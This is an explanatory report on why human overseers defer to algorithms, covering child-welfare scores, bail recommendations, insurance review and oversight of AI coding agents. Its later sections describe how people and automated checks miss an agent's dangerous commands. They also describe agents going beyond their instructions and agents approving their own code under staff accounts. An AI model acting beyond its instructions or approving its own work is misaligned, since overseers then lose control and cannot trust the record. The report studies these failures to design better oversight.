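Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier contact with child services. The staff could also hear the caller's account and look up the records themselves. They needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation in the cases with the highest risk that a child would be removed from home.

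The county later discovered that a fault had been entering some of the data wrongly, often as zero, so some of the scores shown to staff were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this as a natural experiment, an accident that changes one thing much as a researcher might, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the staff's decisions.

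Staff often did not follow the wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise. When the screen wrongly showed that declining a case needed a supervisor's approval, they sent 57% for investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

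The county's follow-up decisions suggest that these departures were sensible. Among investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and in 15% of the others. Nobody knows how many of the cases that staff declined to investigate needed services.

Staff in the natural experiment used the tool, but they did not rely only on the score it displayed. After the tool was introduced, their decisions became more closely aligned with the recalculated scores. But among cases with similar displayed scores, the rate of investigation differed depending on whether the scores were right or wrong.

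That staff investigated more of the cases with scores that were too low does not show that they noticed the errors. Someone who ignored the score on a particular call and judged only the family's history and the caller's account would also have investigated more of these cases, because they were riskier than their scores indicated. The fault also did not affect cases at random. It replaced real values with zeros, which changed little for families with no history in the records.

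Among cases that should have had the highest-risk label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that they could recognise such cases without the tool's help. It is puzzling, then, that the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. Perhaps the tool's arrival prompted staff to look more closely at the records in general, but a retrospective study can't establish this.

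The staff's options never varied, which matters most for the structural explanation. All of them could depart from the score, open the records and listen to the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the freedom to contradict the tool reduced the damage from the fault. This is true in that a fully automated system would have acted on every wrong score, but the study cannot show how much of the staff's success came from that freedom and how much from their information or skill. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and that people hired later might do worse.

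Lyell's medical students also had correct information and could dismiss a wrong alert, yet most followed it, so the hotline staff's experience may partly explain the difference.

### Who sets the options

The hotline staff could correct the score's effect on a case but not the score itself. Their good decisions may have helped conceal the fault, since a tool causes fewer visible failures when people work around its errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the fault if the screen had displayed the data behind each score, though they might also have trusted those data and stopped checking the original records.

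Choosing among the available actions is a separate power from deciding which actions are available. The Bronx prescribers could type any number, but someone else had chosen the default of 10 that the software filled in on thousands of prescriptions. Each prescriber chose freely, and no single prescription would reveal the default's influence, which appeared only when Bachhuber and colleagues compared groups of clinics. An investigator who asks only whether an overseer could have chosen differently will miss this kind of influence.

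In the drug trial, clinicians could get an exception for one patient by phoning the pharmacy. Removing the block for everyone took a decision by the ethics board, which had required monthly monitoring for unintended harm. Without that monitoring, the hospital might have seen only a large fall in dangerous prescriptions and kept the block.

None of these studies let decision-makers redesign their own options, so they provide no evidence that overseers would design them better. Clinicians who found the block annoying might have voted to remove it in the first week, before anyone knew whether it was preventing bleeds.

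## Changing the cost of checking and disagreeing

Many overseers can open the evidence and reject a recommendation, but both take time, and rejecting one may also bring blame. An insurance reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation could have rejected it, but the company decided how hard the files are to read and how long the override form is. The cognitive and structural explanations therefore both apply. To choose a remedy, the organisation has to work out which of these burdens matter, and to whom.

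### When a check is worth making

A simple rule is to check a recommendation when the chance that it is wrong, p, multiplied by the loss that a check would avoid, L, exceeds the verification cost, c:

p × L > c

If correcting an error also brings an override cost, k, the check avoids a loss of only L − k, and the rule becomes:

p × (L − k) > c

If k is larger than L, the overseer gains nothing by checking. The rule also assumes that a check always reveals an error if there is one, and that the overseer has time to check. The insurance reviewer has time to check only about 21 claims a day.

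The result depends on whose loss L is. Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim for $3,000, and one in ten of these recommendations is wrong. The reviewer values their time at $36 an hour, so a 15-minute check costs $9 and the 20-minute form costs $12. A wrong refusal costs the claimant $3,000. The reviewer loses a $200 bonus only if the claimant complains, which happens one time in 50, so the reviewer's expected loss from a wrong refusal is $4.

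The $9 check is worthwhile for the claimant because it would avoid an expected loss of about $300. The reviewer gains nothing from it, because even after finding an error, the reviewer would do better to accept the wrong refusal and risk $4 than to spend $12 on the form. The company keeps the $3,000 when a claim is wrongly refused, so it has little financial reason to correct this.

Telling this reviewer that the software makes more mistakes than they thought would not help, because they gain nothing by finding one. Abolishing the form would not be enough, since the reviewer would then gain an average of $0.40 from a check that costs $9. An error cue that cut the check to 20 seconds, or $0.20, would also not be enough if the form remained. With both changes, the reviewer would gain an average of $0.40 from a $0.20 check and should start checking. This is one reason why a cue might have little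 effect until disagreeing becomes cheap, and a large effect after that.

How much the reviewer cares about the claimant also matters. A reviewer who gave the claimant's loss a thirtieth of the weight of their own would count a wrong refusal as a loss of $104. With the original form and files, a check would then be worth $9.20, slightly more than it costs. If the same reviewer believed that only one recommendation in 100 was wrong, the check would be worth $0.92 and they would skip it. Accurate information about the software's error rate would therefore change this reviewer's behaviour, but not the selfish reviewer's.

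### Making checks easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people respond to costs and benefits in this way. They define overreliance as agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, and treat it as a strategic choice rather than an inevitable result of how people think. Their evidence comes from the maze experiments described in Romeo and Conti's review.

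The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the difficulty of the maze. In easy mazes, people overrelied on the AI equally whether or not it explained its answer. In harder ones, explanations reduced overreliance, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Two more experiments varied the explanations, and easier ones reduced overreliance more. In a fourth, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. In the last, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard mazes.

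Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations failed in many earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage can be as much work as reading the passage. Their account also fits the 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which effort mattered far more than beliefs about computers when information was hard to obtain.

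A cost-benefit theory could explain any result after the fact, which is the same objection Dekker and Hollnagel raised to complacency as an explanation. These experiments largely avoid the problem because the researchers predicted the effects of difficulty and pay before varying both.

The maze results may not apply to jobs where a careful check still leaves the checker unsure. The participants also earned more for being right, whereas an overseer may gain almost nothing from catching an error that harms somebody else.

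### A penalty for being wrong alone

Overriding a recommendation can have serious consequences that appear only later. For example, a doctor who skips a test that the software recommended may face trouble only if the patient turns out to be ill. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of penalty mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*.

In one of their examples, a judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial or release them. Jailing someone who would have behaved well costs c₁, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court costs c₂. If the judge puts the chance of such misconduct at q, release has an expected cost of q·c₂ and jail has an expected cost of (1 − q)·c₁. The judge should therefore release the defendant when:

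q ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail, and the judge expects an extra penalty, Δ, for releasing someone against this advice who then misbehaves. The judge will release the defendant only when:

q ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 4, a judge who expects no penalty releases anyone with a risk of up to 20%. With a penalty of 5, the limit falls to 10%. A judge who puts the risk at 15% will then jail the defendant, even though release is the better decision by the judge's own estimate. That estimate already takes the algorithm's advice into account, so the judge jails the defendant because the recommendation has increased the penalty for one kind of mistake, not because the judge trusts the algorithm too much.

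McLaughlin and Spiess show that this makes people follow recommendations too closely and fail to use what they know. For instance, a judge may learn something important from a defendant's answers in court but not act on it.

A penalty for wrong overrides and an override form deter different reviewers. The form takes 20 minutes even if the reviewer is certain that the software is wrong. The penalty matters little to a reviewer who is certain, but a lot to one who is only fairly sure.

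One remedy in the model is to recommend the safe action less often if people are afraid to reject that recommendation. Another is to give no recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. This withholds information, but it lets people use their own judgement without going against a recommendation. The model contains no data, and a designer would need to know roughly how large the penalty for rejecting a recommendation is before using the model.

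The penalty for departing from a recommendation can be structural or cognitive. It is structural if an institution audits people who depart from the recommendation, or if the public blames them. It is cognitive if people treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from it. Both enter the equation as the same Δ, so behaviour that fits the equation doesn't show whether the organisation should change its audits or how its screen presents the recommendation.

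### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Real systems usually introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, so their effects are hard to separate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies an exception. From March 2011, a checklist in Kentucky scored each arrested person's risk of being rearrested or missing court from 0 to 24. A court officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge decided within a few minutes whether the person had to post money to leave jail.

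In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how the risk score was calculated. Judges could already hear the risk level, so if recommendations affect judges only by informing them of the risk, the law should have changed nothing.

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Relative to people at high risk, people at low or moderate risk became 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, from a starting rate of 31%.

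A second comparison covered people with almost the same score, just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". The remaining 6.2 points are an estimate of the recommendation's own effect, an increase of about 40% on the 16% rate just above the line.

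The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, a step that had been optional. Albright therefore compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same, and estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, and whose low risk would have been obvious without a score.

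The effort of disagreeing can't easily explain these results, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk". Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point out that they had followed the state's advice if someone they released committed a crime. In the numerical example above, if this protection reduced the cost of a mistaken release from 4 to 2, the judge's limit would rise from 20% to 33% without any change in the estimated risk.

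However, Albright inferred this from the judges' decisions and did not measure how much blame they expected. Judges may instead have taken the law as a statement of how much risk the public should accept, and respected it. Advice from a legislature also carries an authority that advice from a company's software lacks. Because the state had changed its scoring method in March 2011, the study has less than three months of data from before the law. The explanation is therefore less secure than the main finding, which is that judges who had much the same risk information decided differently once a recommendation came with it.

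Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) on sentencing guidelines in other courts, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. These errors affected the sentences judges gave, whether the recommendation was too high or too low.

### Blame and accountability

Much of the evidence that people expect blame for departing from a recommendation is anecdotal. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over a low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not match the risk assessment. A school therapist described a similar worry about letting a child go after software had rated the child high risk.

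An organisation can test whether such fears are justified. The insurance company could show its managers files that contain the same wrong decision and vary only whether the reviewer followed the software or overrode it. If the managers want harsher consequences for the override, the fears are justified and the company has to change how it treats reviewers. If the managers treat both alike but reviewers expect harsher consequences for overriding, the company can correct that false belief.

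Making overseers more accountable may not get them to check more. Imposed accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier and Skitka's experiment, and stressing responsibility didn't increase checking in Kupfer's hiring experiment. One difficulty is that accountability can give people a reason to check if they have to answer for every wrong decision, but a reason to agree if they have to answer only for their overrides.

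Employers can also give overseers more to lose from a mistake while making mistakes harder to catch. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that employees often remain responsible for their decisions after a system is introduced, although they had no say in adopting it and may only partly understand it. Their employers also expect them to decide faster.

Making it easier to disagree with an algorithm does not always improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. In contrast, staff at the Allegheny County hotline mostly departed from faulty scores in sensible ways. An organisation should find out whether existing overrides are better than the advice they replace before it makes overriding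 easier. Making the advice easier to check is a safer first step, because it gives people a better basis for deciding whether to follow it.

### Who sets the cost and who weighs it

The override form is both a structural and a cognitive cause of deference, because the company imposes it but it deters only reviewers who mind filling it in enough to avoid overriding. Spatola (2026) emphasises the structural side in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, arguing that performance incentives and approval from superiors can make reliance on automation "socially and cognitively rational". If so, teaching people to reason better would not stop them from deferring and might make them defer more consistently.

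The company can test whether expecting to fill in the form deters reviewers from overriding recommendations. It could abolish the form for everyone but at first tell only half the reviewers. If only the informed half started to override wrong recommendations, the expectation had been deterring them, and the company could remove it for everyone by announcing the change. If neither group changed, the form was probably not the main obstacle, and the company should look at trust, habit or the effort of checking recommendations.

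Reviewers who seldom check because it takes too much effort can also get worse at checking. Spatola reports research in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. A reviewer who seldom opens a file because reading it takes 15 minutes may eventually need 25 minutes to make sense of one. By then, the reviewer may need practice as well as a shorter form.

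### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth concerns staff who may have risked a lot by disagreeing with software. The software, nH Predict, comes from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth and compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth uses it for people in skilled nursing facilities with Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the public programme for older Americans.

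The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes Gene Lokken, who fractured a leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth denies using it to make coverage decisions, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves this question for later in the case.

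The most important claim about how hard it is to override a prediction comes from journalism, and no court has ruled on it. According to Potter, the health news outlet STAT reported from internal documents that naviHealth had set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, staff could hardly deviate from the prediction. If it applied to their average, they could lengthen one patient's stay, but only by shortening another's.

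The "90% error rate" that many accounts of the case repeat is also an allegation, and a misleading one. The plaintiffs say that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can infer almost nothing from those 20 appeals about the other 9,980 denials. If so few patients did appeal, staff who wrongly ended someone's care would seldom have heard about it, much like the insurance reviewer whose claimants rarely complain.

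The evidence that denials increased is firmer. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But because UnitedHealth began using the subsidiary and its software at the same time, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the predictions and how much from new managers or targets. The figure also doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

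The surviving claims are about whether UnitedHealth kept to its plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review they were promised. On this theory, failing to provide real human review harms even members whose claims the company decided correctly.

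By October 2026, the case had not reached trial, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had not decided whether it could proceed as a class action. In September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint, and the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October. The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the request to certify a class and called for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have moved, since the court asked both sides in September to propose extensions, and Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order from 18 September.

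The documents that UnitedHealth has to produce could be better evidence than the denial rate of why staff deferred to nH Predict, if they did. In March 2026, the court ordered it to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how long care should last. The records go back to November 2017, more than a year and a half before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict. If managers started to penalise staff for departing from the predictions after the software arrived, those penalties would be a plausible cause of the increase in denials. If the records show no such penalties, and staff still followed predictions that the patients' medical files contradicted, trust in the software or a lack of time to read the files would be a more likely cause.

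## Choosing an oversight design

Once an organisation knows why its overseers defer to a system, it can match the remedy to the cause.

| What the investigation found | What to change |
|---|---|
| Overseers cannot check the cases they have to approve | Reduce the number of cases, add overseers, or stop counting approval as a safeguard |
| Overseers suffer for disagreeing | The penalty |
| Overseers have the time and power to correct errors but miss them | The information they see, or the procedure they follow |
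| Overseers agree because the system is right | Nothing |

It makes sense to rule out the last row first by auditing a random sample of approvals. If the insurance software made one $50 mistake in every 1,000 claims, a 15-minute check would cost $9 and prevent an average loss of five cents, so reviewers who approved everything unread would be using their time well.

In the running example, however, the software is wrong in six claims out of 60, and more than one row applies. The reviewer has time for at most 24 proper checks a day, and the 20-minute override form penalises disagreement. If the reviewer makes fewer checks than time allows, habit or trust may also be part of the problem.

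### Redesigning the insurance review

The most direct way to fix a shortage of time is to hire more people. With two more reviewers, the company could check all 60 claims even if it kept the form. At $36 an hour, they would cost $432 a day and catch the nearly four errors that one diligent reviewer misses. If each error wrongly denies someone $3,000, claimants would gain nearly $12,000 a day, but the company would have to pay that amount as well as the reviewers' wages.

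The company could instead send the reviewer fewer claims. For example, the software might decide the 36 smallest claims and leave 24 for the reviewer. The reviewer would do as many proper checks as before, but on the claims with the most money at stake, and nobody could mistakenly think a person had examined the other 36. Romanchuk and Bondar call this explicit system autonomy, in which the organisation lets the system act and accepts liability for the results. They concede that the legal and governance frameworks for this are largely undeveloped.

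A cheaper option is to have a second program rank the recommendations by how likely they are to be wrong, and to review the top 24. If four of the six errors land in that group, a reviewer catches four errors in the same 360 minutes, compared with an average of 2.4 when the 24 claims are chosen at random. Catching all four requires the company to abolish the override form as well. With the form, the reviewer would have time for only about 20 of the 24 claims and would catch about 3.3 errors on average.

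Random selection would also find four or more errors on about one day in six, so the company needs several weeks of results before it credits the ranking for the errors found.

The ranking also creates a new risk, because an error near the bottom of the list will never be checked, whereas it would have a 40% chance if the reviewer chose files at random. If the ranking program cannot recognise forged invoices, forgeries will keep getting through unnoticed because the reviewer never opens those files. This is most likely if the ranking relies on the same data as the software it is supposed to check.

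The company can limit the risk by reserving a few checks for claims chosen at random. If the reviewer checks the top 20 claims and four random ones from the other 40 each day, the reviewer catches an average of about 3.6 errors instead of 4. But over 20 working days, the reviewer checks 80 low-ranked claims and finds about five errors that the ranking missed, which may be enough to reveal a pattern.

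Reviewers may still have to give reasons after the form is abolished. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition that would have reversed it. For example, a reviewer might write that they would have refused a claim if the repair had taken place before the accident. If this takes a minute for each claim checked, it leaves time for one or two fewer checks a day. It doesn't make overriding more work than agreeing, because the reviewer writes such a sentence either way. It also gives a colleague something to test.

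Reviewers could still fear blame after the form is gone. Albright's bail study suggests that a recommendation can protect people who follow it from blame, so the company may need to offer the same protection to reviewers who override a recommendation for a documented reason.

If reviewers have enough time and nothing to fear but still miss errors, the company should look at changing what the screen shows and how reviews are done. It could display the document that contradicts a recommendation, or have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the recommendation, though the evidence for the second measure is mixed.

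### Agents that ask for permission

Now suppose the company replaces its software with an AI agent that reads each file, writes to the claimant and makes the payment, taking ten steps per claim. If the reviewer has to approve every step, 60 claims produce 600 requests a day, or one every 36 seconds.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone shows little about how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

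The testers had the power to refuse, so inattention is a likely cause. But they weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start. Even if the cause is inattention, the best remedy may be structural, since the agent's designers decide how often it requests approval.

Other evidence suggests that people are overloaded. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. Of these 105, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking,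 and 31 involved an uninformative request, typically one that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the code may also have improved. The paper checks whether the shift was specific to particular agents, but this check can't rule out that all the agents improved. Planted commands provide stronger evidence because the researchers know which answers were wrong.

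Users who let an agent approve more of its own actions can still be supervising it. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that new users let the agent approve everything itself about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

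Anthropic's solution was to ask for human approval less often. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have by default used an automated check that blocks risky commands. In the test, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so also requiring human approval for every command would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic sells this product, and the test used commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to. Users know what they meant, so answering questions about their intentions is probably a better use of their attention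 than reviewing hundreds of routine commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fewer decisions, or whole batches

Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and propose several ways to ration it. Under "bounded autonomy", the organisation specifies what an agent may do without approval. "Action gating" stops the agent before a consequential step until someone verifies it, and may offer alternatives instead of a single action to accept or reject. In "batch review", the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together.

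The insurance agent could read files and draft letters freely but would have to stop before sending a refusal or a payment. This would cut the reviewer's decisions from 600 a day to 60. That is still more than the reviewer can check, so the company would also need more staff or a rule that allowed small payments without review.

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, want designers to set in advance where AI must stop for a person's decision. In their example, researchers use AI to sort texts into categories. One agent may propose categories, but a person has to accept, change or reject each of them. A second agent cannot apply the categories until people have discussed and validated them. The software enforces these stops, so they don't depend on anyone's vigilance. Lehle and Kaesmayr haven't tested the design, though, and the software can't ensure that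 the person who accepts a category has thought about it.

Some evidence suggests that people take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. Asking for approval less often is also unlikely to be enough, since the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

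The content of the request also matters. An agent might copy customer records into a folder and later publish that folder, and each step could look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested requests that gave people more information about an action and its consequences. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions with a conventional request, 39 with a chronological log, and 29 with a display organised around consequences. Approvals of legitimate actions fell slightly, from 110 of 120 with the conventional request to 103 with the consequence display.

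Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The log and the consequence display contained the same facts, and the difference in their results could be due to chance. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. People who see one unsafe request among hundreds would probably do worse.

Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making somebody responsible for the results of a whole batch instead of each decision in it. Suppose a manager at the insurance company is responsible for the day's 60 claims and checks 24 at random. If the batch has six errors, the manager will almost always find at least one. A reviewer who approves claims individually would correct the errors they found and let the other claims through. The manager can infer that the unchecked claims probably contain errors too, hold all of them and demand that someone fix the software.

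This delays 54 correct decisions, and it works poorly for rare errors. If only one claim in 60 is wrong, 24 random checks will miss it 60% of the time.

| Design | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Short tasks with a few risky steps | People stop reading, or miss harm spread over several steps |
| Approve a few consequential steps | Actions that are serious and hard to reverse | The designer may not foresee which steps are consequential |
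| Take responsibility for a batch | Many similar actions that are easy to reverse | Rare errors escape the sample, and harm may occur before anyone looks |

An organisation can combine these. The insurance agent's large payments could each need approval, while one person took responsibility for all the small ones.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers not benefit from the output they approve. This is hard to arrange with a coding agent, because the person who approves its commands is usually the one who wants the task finished.

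### Loss of skill

People whose job consists only of approvals may gradually get worse at it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. People lose skills they don't use, so the operators of a highly automated system are least prepared for the rare occasions when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Experts get out of practice, and newcomers who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skills to judge its work.

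They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents using approval as a sign of success, tired overseers who approve any confident summary will reward confident summaries. Overseers would then find it even easier to approve later agents' work without thinking.

The evidence for this is weaker than the slogan suggests. Some of it comes from people who write essays with AI rather than people who have overseen agents for years, and the feedback loop is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

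If they are right, reviewers who lack the time to check claims will eventually lack the skill too, which makes the structural and cognitive causes of their deference harder to tell apart.

Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and enforced breaks. The insurance reviewer could decide the four random claims each day before seeing the software's recommendation. This would give the reviewer practice and let the company track their unaided accuracy over several months. If accuracy fell while the claims stayed equally difficult, the reviewer would probably be losing skill.

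### When the system is more accurate than its overseers

The main objection to giving overseers more freedom is that they may add more errors than they correct. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of wrong recommendations but also overrides 2% of correct ones. If the software is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, the reviewer corrects 80 errors and adds 18. If the software improves and is wrong on only 10, the same reviewer corrects 8 errors and adds about 20.

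The bail study by Angelova and colleagues supports this objection. In its 37,855 cases from a large city in the eastern United States, 62 judges overrode the algorithm 18% of the time. A judge who overrides might be more lenient than the algorithm rather than worse at predicting misconduct, meaning that a defendant commits a crime or misses court. The researchers therefore compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

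This required estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could extrapolate from judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk.

In the study, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random. The best 10% outperformed the algorithm, although they had similar experience to their colleagues and overrode it about as often, for similar defendants.

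The difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's arrest for a serious violent offence.

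Letting only the best judges override would require identifying them, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to do so reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases each. An insurance company would have the same difficulty picking out its best reviewers from a few weeks of overrides.

The objection applies less strongly to decisions that people can check. The bail judges were predicting someone's future behaviour from a report, usually before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. An insurance reviewer who discovers a forged invoice has evidence that the software lacked. The company could therefore make overrides quick but require reviewers to name the document that supports each one. This would let them correct the errors they can prove without encouraging them to reject advice on a hunch.

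### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Some systems are too flawed to use, however well an organisation designs the oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms seem legitimate. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a judge's use of a risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, partly because judges remained free to disagree with the score, but that freedom protects defendants only if judges can recognise a bad score.

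Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

Hotline staff in Allegheny County mostly made sensible decisions despite faulty scores, so human oversight can work. It may not work elsewhere, which is a reason to demand evidence for each system, as Green does. Under his proposal, however, a public body can approve a long technical justification as carelessly as a reviewer approves a claim. Rejecting an imperfect algorithm can also leave people with human decisions that are worse.

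Green also warns that oversight policies shift blame from the institutions that adopt an algorithm to the front-line staff who use it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people who take this blame to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

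The examples in *Moral crumple zones*, a column in the Observer, are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic, and the safety driver of an Uber test car. After the Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The driver had been looking at a phone, so people in this position aren't always blameless. But punishing one inattentive driver doesn't change a job that requires watching a car drive itself for hours.

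A fairer rule is to match responsibility to control. If the insurance reviewer can check only 24 of the 60 claims, the company should hold the reviewer responsible for those 24 and take responsibility for the other 36 itself. This also gives the company a reason to care about the claims nobody reads.

### Measuring whether the redesign worked

After a redesign, the company should again measure how often reviewers follow wrong recommendations, using planted errors, and how often they reject correct ones. If it expects the share of errors caught to rise from 40% to 67%, as in the ranking example, it needs about 50 planted errors before the change and 50 after. Staff must intercept the claims with planted errors before they affect a real customer.

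The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If the company plants only errors that its ranking program recognises easily, they will all appear near the top of the list, and the results will overstate the reviewer's performance. The random checks of low-ranked claims help guard against this.

The company should also measure the share of overrides that take effect. Staff can check in the payment system whether each override still stands a month later. If managers or software have reversed 8 of 20 overrides, 60% took effect. A low share might mean that the override button is a pseudo-option, or that managers are correcting bad overrides, so someone needs to check whether the reversals were right.

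With AI agents, the company also has to establish that a person made the decision at all. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where coding agents used the staff's accounts. In 71 cases, an agent gave the approval that allowed new code into the main version of the product, and the platform recorded it the same way it records a person's. Nobody had separately recorded what the staff decided, and the author could not reconstruct it. Agents therefore need their own accounts, without permission to approve their own work.

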